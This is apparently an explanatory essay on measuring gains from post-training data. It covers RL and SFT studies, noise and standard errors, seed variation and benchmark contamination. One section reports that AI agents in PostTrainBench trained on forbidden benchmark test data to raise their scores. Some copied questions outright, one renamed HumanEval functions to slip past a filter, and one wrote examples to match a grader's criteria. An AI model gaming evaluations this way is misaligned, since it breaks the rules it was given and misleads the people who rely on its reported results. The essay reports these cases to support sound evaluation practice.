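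The lift also depended on whether the harness kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns. When it did, the starting model scored 37.6 and the step-200 checkpoint 40.3, a lift of 2.7 points. When it discarded that reasoning, they scored 32.3 and 38.5, a lift of 6.2 points. The same training looks more than twice as valuable when the reasoning is discarded, mainly because the starting model scores lower.

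Jiang and colleagues think the model first learned whatever carried over to other applications and then went on fitting the training tasks. Scores on new tasks from LegoEnv would help test this. If those scores rose along with the reward, the model was still learning the skill but could not apply it in unfamiliar software, and if they stayed flat, it was probably memorising the training tasks.

Training on these environments also weakened some abilities, but only with SFT. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two weaker models on successful attempts at the tasks, and the models' scores on a test of declining unnecessary tool calls fell from 83.2 to 75.0 and from 84.6 to 79.4. One model's score for multi-turn tool use also fell, from 63.3 to 54.1. Every task in the set requires at least one change to the records, so the examples never show a model correctly doing nothing. After RL on Qwen3.8-27B,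 the score for declining calls barely changed, from 79.7 to 79.4. A task set with no cases where doing nothing is correct still needs a regression test, because RL will not reward restraint either.

Training the same starting model on ThinkingBox's tasks produced a much larger gain. Li, Ko and colleagues found that after RL with ThinkingBox's graders, Qwen3.8-27B solved 60.78% of the 507 benchmark tasks on average, up from 51.70%. According to the Microsoft post, the run lasted 50 steps and used tasks outside the benchmark, and the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. Gains ranged from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in IT support for a bank. The larger gain does not show that ThinkingBox has better training tasks than LegoEnv, because ThinkingBox's benchmark uses the same simulated systems and style of grading as its training rewards, while AutomationBench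 tests transfer to different software.

### CoreCraft and CrossEnv

Mehta and colleagues measured both kinds of gain in their CoreCraft study of a simulated customer-support department. They randomly split the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing, then trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass over the training tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A judging model checked every answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. The held-out score counted a task as passed only if the answer met all the criteria.

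The score on the 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, equivalent to about 17 more tasks. Partial credit in training led to more finished tasks, but the same kind of judge graded both training and test, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what the judge accepts. Surge AI also used the held-out set during training, and any choice based on those scores would favour the trained model.

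Outside tests with other graders reduce that concern. The score on τ²-Bench Retail, another customer-service test, rose from 68.7 to 76.1. On Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks cover very different software, the average score over three runs rose from 18.8 to 25.6. The model solved 19 of those tasks in all three runs, up from 10. The smallest gain was 2.0 points on a test of simple tool calls, where the starting model already scored 91.5.

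Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain to the realism, variety and quality of the environment. But their only control was the untrained model, as in Surge AI's coding study, and they leave a comparison with less realistic task sets to future work.

Yu and colleagues compared RL on tasks that use one simulated service with RL on CrossEnv tasks, which link several. In a CrossEnv task, the model may need a flight's arrival time from one service to book a restaurant in another. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 800 solutions to single-service tasks. They then ran RL twice from that checkpoint, once on each kind of task.

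| Benchmark (tasks) | Untrained | After SFT | RL on single services | RL on linked services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (375) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| DeepPlanning (120) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Claw-Eval (195) | 14.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 20.0 |

The model trained on linked tasks outscored the one trained on single-service tasks on all three benchmarks, by 2.7, 0.8 and 4.6 points. These margins equal about ten tasks on τ²-bench, about nine on Claw-Eval and only one on DeepPlanning. Yu and colleagues also found that the model trained on linked tasks correctly reused earlier results in 11.7% of cases, against 1.7% for the other model, and met all of a task's goals together in 8.3%, against none. These percentages fit a sample of about 60 cases, in which 8.3% would be five.

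The shared starting checkpoint makes this a better test of the tasks than a comparison with the untrained model, but Yu and colleagues don't give the size of the single-service run. If that run had fewer tasks or steps, some of the difference could come from the amount of training. Linked tasks also tend to be longer and harder, so the result does not isolate the effect of the links.

In the τ²-bench row, the lift depends on the control. RL on linked tasks has a lift of 3.0 points over the fine-tuned checkpoint but zero over the untrained model, because RL only recovered what SFT had lost.

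### What RL adds after fine-tuning

Few studies measure how much RL adds to a model that has already learned from good examples of the same tasks. Sagtani and Garg did so with 1,877 generated problems, each describing a failed AI training job. The model has to identify the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program grades the answer and gives partial credit.

The original plan was to compare SFT with RL. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SFT raised the average score from 31.1 to 78.5 out of 100, while 15 steps of RL raised it only to 31.4. The researchers therefore changed the question to how much RL adds after SFT. Before the full run, they wrote down their hypotheses, their tests and the wording they would use for small or absent effects. This preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

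In the full run, SFT made two passes over 1,200 correct answers, and RL took 60 steps with groups of eight. One test used familiar kinds of problems, and the other, the shifted test, used wordings and variants that appeared in neither training nor the pilot.

| Training | Familiar test (200 tasks) | Shifted test (241 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| RL only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
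| SFT, then RL | 83.0 | 85.8 |

SFT added 51.5 points on the shifted test. Sagtani and Garg measured what RL added after that on problems they had chosen in advance, those involving calculations or interacting faults. On the 168 such problems in the shifted test, RL added 0.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68). On the 180 in the familiar test, it added 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51, which includes zero).

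After SFT, the model could still have gained 14.5 points on the shifted test, but RL achieved only about 2% of that, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the result. Sagtani and Garg propose that the remaining errors were the same in every attempt. When they tested the fine-tuned model three times on each problem in the shifted test, it fell short of a perfect score on 163 problems, and its three scores were identical on 89 of those. If the eight attempts in a training group also made the same mistake, they would earn the same partial credit, and the group would provide no learning signal.

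Sagtani and Garg present this as a hypothesis, and three matching scores are weak evidence that all eight scores in a training group would match. If each attempt at a problem has an 85% chance of earning a particular score, three attempts will all earn it about 61% of the time, but eight will do so only about 27% of the time. The training attempts also used a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied. Counting the groups with identical scores during RL would test the hypothesis directly.

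The experiment used one 3B model, one RL method and one random seed. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. The RL stage was also short. At 16 problems per step, its 60 steps covered at most 960 of the 1,200 training problems, whereas SFT used every problem twice. The SFT answers were always correct because they came from the program that generated the problems. With scarce or faulty examples, SFT would probably achieve less and leave more room for RL to improve the model.

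RL after SFT can add much more in other settings. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 124-billion-parameter model to write web applications and then trained it with RL, which raised its average pass rate on MiniAppBench from 26.85% to 41.25%. A developer can get an early indication of which case applies by sampling eight attempts per task from the fine-tuned model and counting the tasks on which all eight get the same score. If this happens on most tasks, an RL run on them is unlikely to be worthwhile without harder tasks, more attempts per task or a grader that distinguishes between failures.

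## Telling a gain from noise

A model tested twice on the same tasks usually gets two different scores, and training twice on the same data usually produces two different models, so part of any measured lift may be luck. Surge AI's trained model solved 474 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, 35 more than the starting model. To credit the training with that gain, a reader needs to know how large a difference luck alone could have produced.

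### Four sources of variation

| Source | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Other, equally suitable tasks might have favoured the other model | More tasks, and the same tasks for both models |
| Answers | The model takes different steps on each attempt | Several attempts at each task |
| Training | The random seed changes the order of the examples and the initial values of any added weights | Several training runs, including runs of the control |
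| Test setup | Harness, hardware, time limits and benchmark version | The same setup for both models |

Repeating the evaluation averages out only the variation in a model's answers. A developer who tests one trained model 50 times gets a good estimate of how that model performs on those tasks, but still doesn't know what a second training run would have produced.

An agent's answers can vary a lot between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Runs differed even at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Two such runs on the same Django task began with the same 93 tokens,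 but in one the agent then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Scores vary more on a small test. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5B reasoning model and several versions of it trained further with RL, ten times each. The original averaged 28.7, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Open-RS1, one of the RL versions, averaged 28.9, with a standard deviation of 6.0. With that much variation, if each of these two models were tested once, their scores would differ by 8 points or more about 30% of the time. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on such tests, but these disappeared on re-evaluation. Another RL version, DeepScaleR, did improve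 on the original, by 8.3 points on the 2024 problems and 8.0 on the 2025 ones.

Differences in test setup can change scores just as much, and averaging doesn't remove the effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters and got AIME scores up to 8 points apart after averaging over several seeds. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the least and the most computing resources. Moderate extra resources mostly prevented spurious failures, but generous extra resources let agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new time, processor and memory limits for this reason.

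Both scores must also come from the same version of the benchmark. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points without any training. The rule for counting crashed runs also matters. Surge AI's trained model made 74 attempts on Terminal-Bench 3, and 8 failed because of the harness. Mehta and colleagues excluded those 8 and reported a gain of 10.7 points, but note that counting them as failures would reduce the gain to 9.4.

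### The standard error of a lift

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that evaluations are experiments and should be analyzed statistically as such. The test tasks are a sample from a much larger population of possible tasks, and the developer wants to know how the model would do on that population. Yet researchers commonly put the highest score in bold without checking whether the difference could be due to chance. Miller recommends reporting each score with its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate will contain the true value in about 95% of experiments.

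If p is the control's score, q is the trained model's score and n is the number of tasks, the simplest standard error for the lift is

SE (unpaired) = √[ (p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) / n ]

For SWE-Bench Pro, the standard error of the lift is √[(0.601 × 0.399 + 0.648 × 0.352) / 731], or 2.5 points. The lift is 35/731, or 4.8 points (4.7 when calculated from the rounded scores). The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 9.7 points, as Mehta and colleagues also report. Since the interval includes zero, the gain is not quite statistically significant.

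But this formula treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of tasks. Both models took the same test, so an unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both scores, and most of that luck cancels in the subtraction. A paired calculation takes this into account by giving each task a value of +1 if only the trained model solved it, −1 if only the control did, and 0 if the outcome was the same. The average of these values is the lift, δ. The average of their squares is d, the share of tasks whose outcome changed. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

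SE (paired) = √[ (d − δ²) / n ]

Suppose the trained model solved 91 tasks that the starting model had failed, and failed 56 that the starting model had solved. The net gain is still 35 tasks, and d is 147/731, or 0.20. The standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the interval becomes 1.6 to 8.0, which excludes zero.

Mehta and colleagues don't report d, although they ran both models on this benchmark and could calculate it. They used an unpaired test, which they describe as conservative. The value of 0.20 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because the interval excludes zero whenever d is below about 0.44. If the two models' successes were independent, d would be 0.47, but real models succeed on the same tasks far more often than independence would predict. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found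 that for many benchmarks the paired variance is close to p × (1 − p). That implies a d of about 0.24 here and an interval of 1.2 to 8.3 points.

These intervals also assume that tasks are independent, but the 731 tasks come from only 11 repositories. If training helped with some repositories and not others, the true uncertainty is larger. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which first adds up the deviations within each group of related tasks:

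SE (clustered) = (1/n) × √[ Σ (sum of deviations in group g)² ]

The outer sum runs over the groups, and a task's deviation is its value of +1, 0 or −1 minus the lift. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error of a single model's score. With as few as 11 groups, the clustered standard error is only a rough estimate, so it is better to show the lift for each repository as well.

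### Small tests and pooled results

The formulas rely on the normal curve and are unreliable for a test like SWE-Marathon, on which Surge AI's model went from 1 solved task out of 20 to 5. An exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, looks only at the tasks whose outcome changed. If training had no effect, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. If the trained model kept the one task that the starting model had solved, there were four gains and no losses. The chance of four tosses all landing the same way is

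p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

so a result this lopsided would occur one time in eight by luck alone. If the trained model lost that task and gained five others, p is 0.22. It takes six gains without a loss to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, the largest in the study, is therefore also the one with the weakest statistical support.

Pooling results across benchmarks can detect a consistent improvement that is too small to establish on any single benchmark. Mehta and colleagues compared the two models within each benchmark and then combined the differences, which avoids comparing scores on easy benchmarks with scores on hard ones. They left out Terminal-Bench 3 because most of its tasks reappear in Terminal-Bench 4. On the remaining five benchmarks, the trained model solved 606 of 1,019 tasks and the starting model solved 535. The pooled gain is 7.0 points,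 with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0 and a p-value of 0.0007. Without the two benchmarks where the starting model's scores came from outside evaluators, the p-value is 0.02.

So the trained model is very probably better at this kind of work than the starting model. The pooled figure doesn't show that it improved on each benchmark, and almost three-quarters of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro. The figure also doesn't show how other training runs would turn out, because all five results come from the same run.

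### How many tasks and attempts

A developer should work out before training whether the test is large enough to detect the gain they hope for. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the gain is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. For a paired comparison with one attempt per task, the number of tasks needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

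The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a 2-point gain when 10% of outcomes change, n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or 1,960 tasks. If 20% change, n doubles to 3,920. Halving the gain quadruples n, so a 1-point gain needs at least 7,840 tasks. Few agent benchmarks are close to that size. When 20% of outcomes change, SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, can reliably detect a gain of about 5.6 points, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks, can reliably detect a gain of about 13 points.

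More attempts per task can partly make up for having few tasks. Some outcomes change because the two models have different abilities, and others because one model happened to succeed or fail on that attempt. With K attempts at each task, Miller's version of the formula separates the two:

SE² = [ ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) / K ] / n

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference in solve rates, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of single attempts by the two models. Extra attempts per task shrink only the terms containing σ₁² and σ₂².

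For lift measurements, the second part is often larger because the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified and found that random variation in the answers contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks. In that case, making four attempts per task would roughly halve the standard error, and about 530 tasks with four attempts each would be as precise as 1,960 tasks with one. This uses slightly more compute, but a developer may find it much easier to run 1,600 more attempts than to write 1,400 more tasks.

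Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes nine full runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether it would also be better on new ones.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can move variation from the attempts into the differences between tasks, where averaging over attempts can't reduce it. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same standard deviation at both.

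### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far describe particular trained models. A developer deciding whether to buy data needs to know the data's general effect, and estimating that takes more than one training run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had to withdraw five conclusions. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain part of the drop.

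Other measurements of seed variation are much smaller:

| Source | Training | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, reasoning in Greek, 35B | 4.4 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | RL, coding, 7B | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | RL, coding, 32B | 0.5 or less |
| *LODESTAR* (2026) | RL, selecting answers to questions | 0.5 |

Each figure comes from only three runs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. For the Greek model, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. *LODESTAR* repeated one run with the same training file, and the score changed by only 0.1 points, so most of the variation between its runs came from the order and grouping of the training questions.

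If s is the standard deviation between training runs, the number of runs needed for each dataset, and for the control, is roughly

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

By this formula, detecting a 2-point gain takes one run each if s is 0.5, four if it is 1.0, and 76 if it is 4.4. The formula underestimates the runs needed when that number is very small, and it assumes that the developer already knows s. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, lists a 2-point gain in accuracy among the claims that one seed can't support. Treating one seed as insufficient is a sensible default until repeated runs have shown that the variation is small. *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, 2026) notes that even 50 seeds can be too few in RL research more generally.

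A gain can pass a paired test and still disappear when the model is retrained with a new seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a 7B model to pick which of three statements about an image is true. They trained it on four different amounts of data, entered the resulting models in a competition, and later retrained each with three new seeds.

| Training examples | Errors, competition model (%) | Errors, mean of three new runs (%) |
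|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9 | 3.97 |
| 2,348 | 3.9 | 4.03 |
| 2,600 | 3.5 | 4.07 |
| 3,000 | 4.0 | 4.07 |

In the competition results, adding 348 examples to the first 2,000 cut errors by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0. A supplier could have presented this as a statistically significant lift. In the new runs, the extra examples made no difference. The interval was correct for the difference between those two models, but that difference came from the random seed rather than the extra examples.

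A developer who has room for only a few extra runs should start by repeating the control. Every candidate dataset's lift is calculated from the control's score, so a single control run that scores low by chance makes all the datasets look better than they are. The repeats also give an estimate of s before anyone has interpreted a result.

Scores from the last few checkpoints of a run give a rough estimate of the noise between runs, with almost no extra compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, pretrained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying either the initial weights or the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the final checkpoints of a single run. On ARC Challenge, a science test, scores over the last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. A lift smaller than such a spread is weak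 evidence of a gain. But steady checkpoints don't guarantee a reliable result in post-training, where an entire run can come out badly, as one of the Greek runs did.

### Reporting the best of many

Picking the best of many datasets inflates the measured lift in the same way as picking the best of many checkpoints. Suppose every dataset has a true lift of zero, each measured lift has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent.

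| Datasets tried | Average lift of the best one | Chance that at least one shows a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 22% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 40% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 92% |

The last column follows from the 2.5% chance that a worthless dataset's measured lift is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 20 worthless datasets, the chance that at least one exceeds that threshold is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Choosing among prompts or benchmarks also raises the chance of a false gain, though choosing among checkpoints raises it less because neighbouring checkpoints get similar results.

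Hoque and Hossain entered ten systems in the competition, which ranked them by their best score, an error rate of 3.5%. Three retrained versions of the best-scoring system averaged 4.07%, no better than the models trained on less data.

If datasets differ in their true lift, the dataset with the highest measured lift is probably better than average, but by less than it appears. Suppose true lifts have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. Then only 1² / (1² + 2²), or a fifth, of that dataset's measured advantage over the average dataset is likely to be real. If it beat the average by 5 points, we would expect a lead of 1 point in a new test.

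One safeguard is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 datasets, the p-value must then be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. For Surge AI's six headline gains, the threshold is 0.0083, and none of them is significant on its own. The smallest p-value is 0.010, on Terminal-Bench 3. The DeepSWE gain just passes, with a p-value of 0.008, if the baseline is Surge AI's own test of the starting model instead of the public score. The pooled result is a single test, so it doesn't need this correction.

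A correction works only if the reader knows how many comparisons were made, and a supplier can leave out the failures. It is safer to write down before training which checkpoint will count, which benchmarks and harness to use, how many attempts and training runs to make, and how to score crashed runs, and then to report every result. Surge AI took some of these steps, and Sagtani and Garg went further by preregistering their analysis.

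Fixing endpoints doesn't help a developer who is searching through many datasets. They should search on the development set, then retrain the winner and the control with new seeds before the final test.

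## Contamination between training data and test

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Adding more tasks and training runs reduces noise but does not remove contamination. Copies in the new dataset inflate the measured lift, because the control was not trained on them. Copies in the starting model's earlier training data affect the scores of both the trained model and the control, and can make the lift look smaller or larger than it is.

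### Test tasks in the new data

Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the new dataset contains 50 of them. Training raises the score by 60 points on those 50 and by 2 points on the other 450. The measured lift is the weighted average:

lift = (50/500) × 60 + (450/500) × 2 = 6.0 + 1.8 = 7.8

More than three-quarters of the reported gain comes from a tenth of the test. Retraining with new seeds would again give a gain of about 7.8, which would very probably pass a significance test.

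A developer who knows which tasks leaked can drop them from both models' scores. If the control solves 40% of both leaked and unleaked tasks, and the trained model solves all 50 leaked tasks and 42% of the other 450, this gives a lift of 2 points. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter correction, which counts every leaked task as wrong and keeps the total number of tasks the same. This gives a cautious estimate of one model's ability, but it can mislead when only one of the two models has seen the tasks. In this example, marking the trained model's leaked tasks wrong cuts its score to 37.8%, so it appears to have lost 2.2 points relative to the control.

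Leaked test items seem to matter more in SFT data than in RL task sets. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), clean SFT raised pass@1 by 11.3 points, and adding benchmark items to the SFT data raised it by another 8.8 on average across six benchmarks. Adding benchmark questions to the RL stage made no significant difference in short runs, probably because an SFT example contains the answer, while an RL grader only scores the model's own attempts. The result could differ in longer runs that repeat the same tasks.

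### Datasets that inherit test tasks

Developers can include test tasks in a dataset without knowing it, because they build most post-training datasets from older ones. *OpenDataArena* traced this ancestry with AI agents that read the documentation of 70 leading datasets, recorded their sources, and then did the same for each source. People reviewed the uncertain links. The map has 411 datasets and 941 links. In the map, Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of maths problems for RL, draws on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. DeepCoder-Preview, a set of programming problems, includes version 5 of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

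Several of the same researchers then counted the exact copies. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, report how much of each benchmark appears in various training sets:

| Training set | Benchmark | Share of the benchmark it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-RL-Data | Omni-MATH | 96.8% |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | Omni-MATH | 79.5% |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 58.0% |
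| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 37.9% |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | Omni-MATH | 28.9% |
| DeepCoder-Preview | LiveCodeBench v5 | 88.1% |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | LiveCodeBench v5 | 44.6% |

Caco-1.3M took nothing directly from Omni-MATH. It inherited the problems from DeepScaleR and Big-Math.

Both benchmarks are among the 22 that *OpenDataArena* uses to rank datasets, and the AM-Thinking dataset ranked first in maths on two models. The leaks can explain only a small part of its 37.7-point maths lift on Qwen2.5-7B. Even if the copies turned every leaked Omni-MATH problem from wrong to right, they would add 28.9 points to one of nine maths benchmarks, or 3.2 points to an equally weighted average. That could still change the order of datasets with similar scores.

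The coding result is much less secure. There are only four coding benchmarks, so the leaked LiveCodeBench problems could account for up to 11.1 points (44.6/4) of the dataset's 18.5-point coding lift on the same model, which is more than half. These upper bounds cover only exact copies of problems from the two benchmarks. Recalculating the rankings without Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench would show how much the leaks changed them.

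### Paraphrases and translations

A training example can reveal how to solve a test task even if the two share no sentences. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test task if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the task. For instance, one test task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a training document contains a differently written function that does the same. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, including all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates for every task in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of their CodeForces test problems, which come from programming contests.

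To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the tasks in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The model's score on the other half, which it had seen no copies of, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on exact copies of the first half raised that score just as much, while training on the most similar non-duplic
examples in Olmo's data barely changed it. So dropping the leaked tasks from a test may not remove all the inflation. In the worked example, some of the 2-point gain on the other 450 tasks could come from the leak.

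Whether this counts as contamination depends partly on the definition, because the gain is similar to the gain on any new tasks from the training source. It may not carry over to other tests. Scores on TrueDetective, a related test, stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the model was close to guessing both before and after training. A model trained on rewritten MBPP tasks did learn something broader, since its score on HumanEval, another Python test, also rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

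A more realistic experiment mixed 500 rewritten MuSR tasks into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. On tasks with no rewritten copies in the training data, three models ended 9.9 to 11.4 points ahead of versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the clean version's score fell late in training.

Translation can also hide copied test questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that training on translated benchmark material can raise scores on the English original. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained two models on benchmark questions in English or in one of seven other languages, then ran a statistical test for memorisation. With MathQA, a set of maths questions, the test detected the English copies in both models but none of the translations. It also missed English copies of two other benchmarks. But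 translated maths problems often keep their numbers and formulas, and *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open model, reports finding hundreds of them by matching sequences of eight tokens.

Some leaks have no visible effect on scores. *Apertus* reports an average score over 13 benchmarks of 0.442 before removing benchmark matches from a fine-tuning mixture and 0.443 after.

### Agents told to raise a score

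AI agents now choose and write training data, and some use test data when their goal is a higher score. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents a small base model, a single GPU, ten hours and one benchmark to improve on. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data, but in an extended round of runs, a judging model flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The judging model can miss contamination or flag clean runs. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the cases it caught did not inflate the ranking.

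The methods ranged from plain copying to rewriting:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave overfitting to GPQA as the purpose.
- Opus 4.6 put HumanEval problems into its training data with "_custom" added to the function names and the logic and test cases unchanged.
- Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of a medical benchmark and wrote training examples to match them.
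- Opus 4.6 also used CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

Some cases look like honest mistakes. The public files of BFCL, a test of calling software functions, label the evaluation questions as "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them. Agents can also try to follow the rule but do it badly. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that rejected any example defining a function with one of about 70 names from HumanEval, but a test problem would have passed if "_custom" had been added to its function name. Developers who let agents build datasets should keep the final test where the agents cannot read it.

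### Test tasks already in the starting model

If the starting model has memorised test answers and already produces them when tested, training has less room to raise its score. In the worked example, if the starting model had already answered the 50 leaked tasks correctly, training would have added nothing on them, and the lift would have been 1.8 points instead of 7.8.

Some recent base models have memorised whole benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if both its full text and its reference answer matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a typo in one problem, and 80% of the school maths test GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of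 GSM8K. ERNIE already scored 100 on HumanEval, so further training cannot raise its score there.

Marking every reproduced item wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models. Its true ability probably lies between those figures, because a model that can recite a school maths problem may well be able to solve it too.

The effect of memorised test answers can also fade during pretraining and return after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start. The contaminated models' advantage jumped when they saw the copies and had almost disappeared by the end. After SFT or RL on clean data, the contaminated models were ahead again,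 by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by about 4 at most. The advantage after SFT was limited to the leaked benchmarks, while RL also produced a smaller advantage on related clean ones.

A dataset with no test tasks in it can still show a lift that comes partly from test tasks leaked into the model's earlier training. Comparing the trained model with the starting model can't remove this effect. Comparing it with a control trained on an equal amount of similar data should remove much of it, since that training would probably improve recall of the same leaked tasks. The reported gaps are also small enough for differences between training runs to matter, and the published error bars don't include those differences.

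### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The best-known case of suspected leakage in a starting model is Qwen2.5, which many post-training experiments use. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular maths test, and checked whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
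|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only the opening words of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, including the number 2²⁴, and answered it correctly. When shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The Qwen result dropped to zero on tests published after the models, which is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen the older problems.

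To test on uncontaminated problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, although they had raised the same model's MATH-500 score. They concluded that the MATH-500 gain had come from remembered answers.

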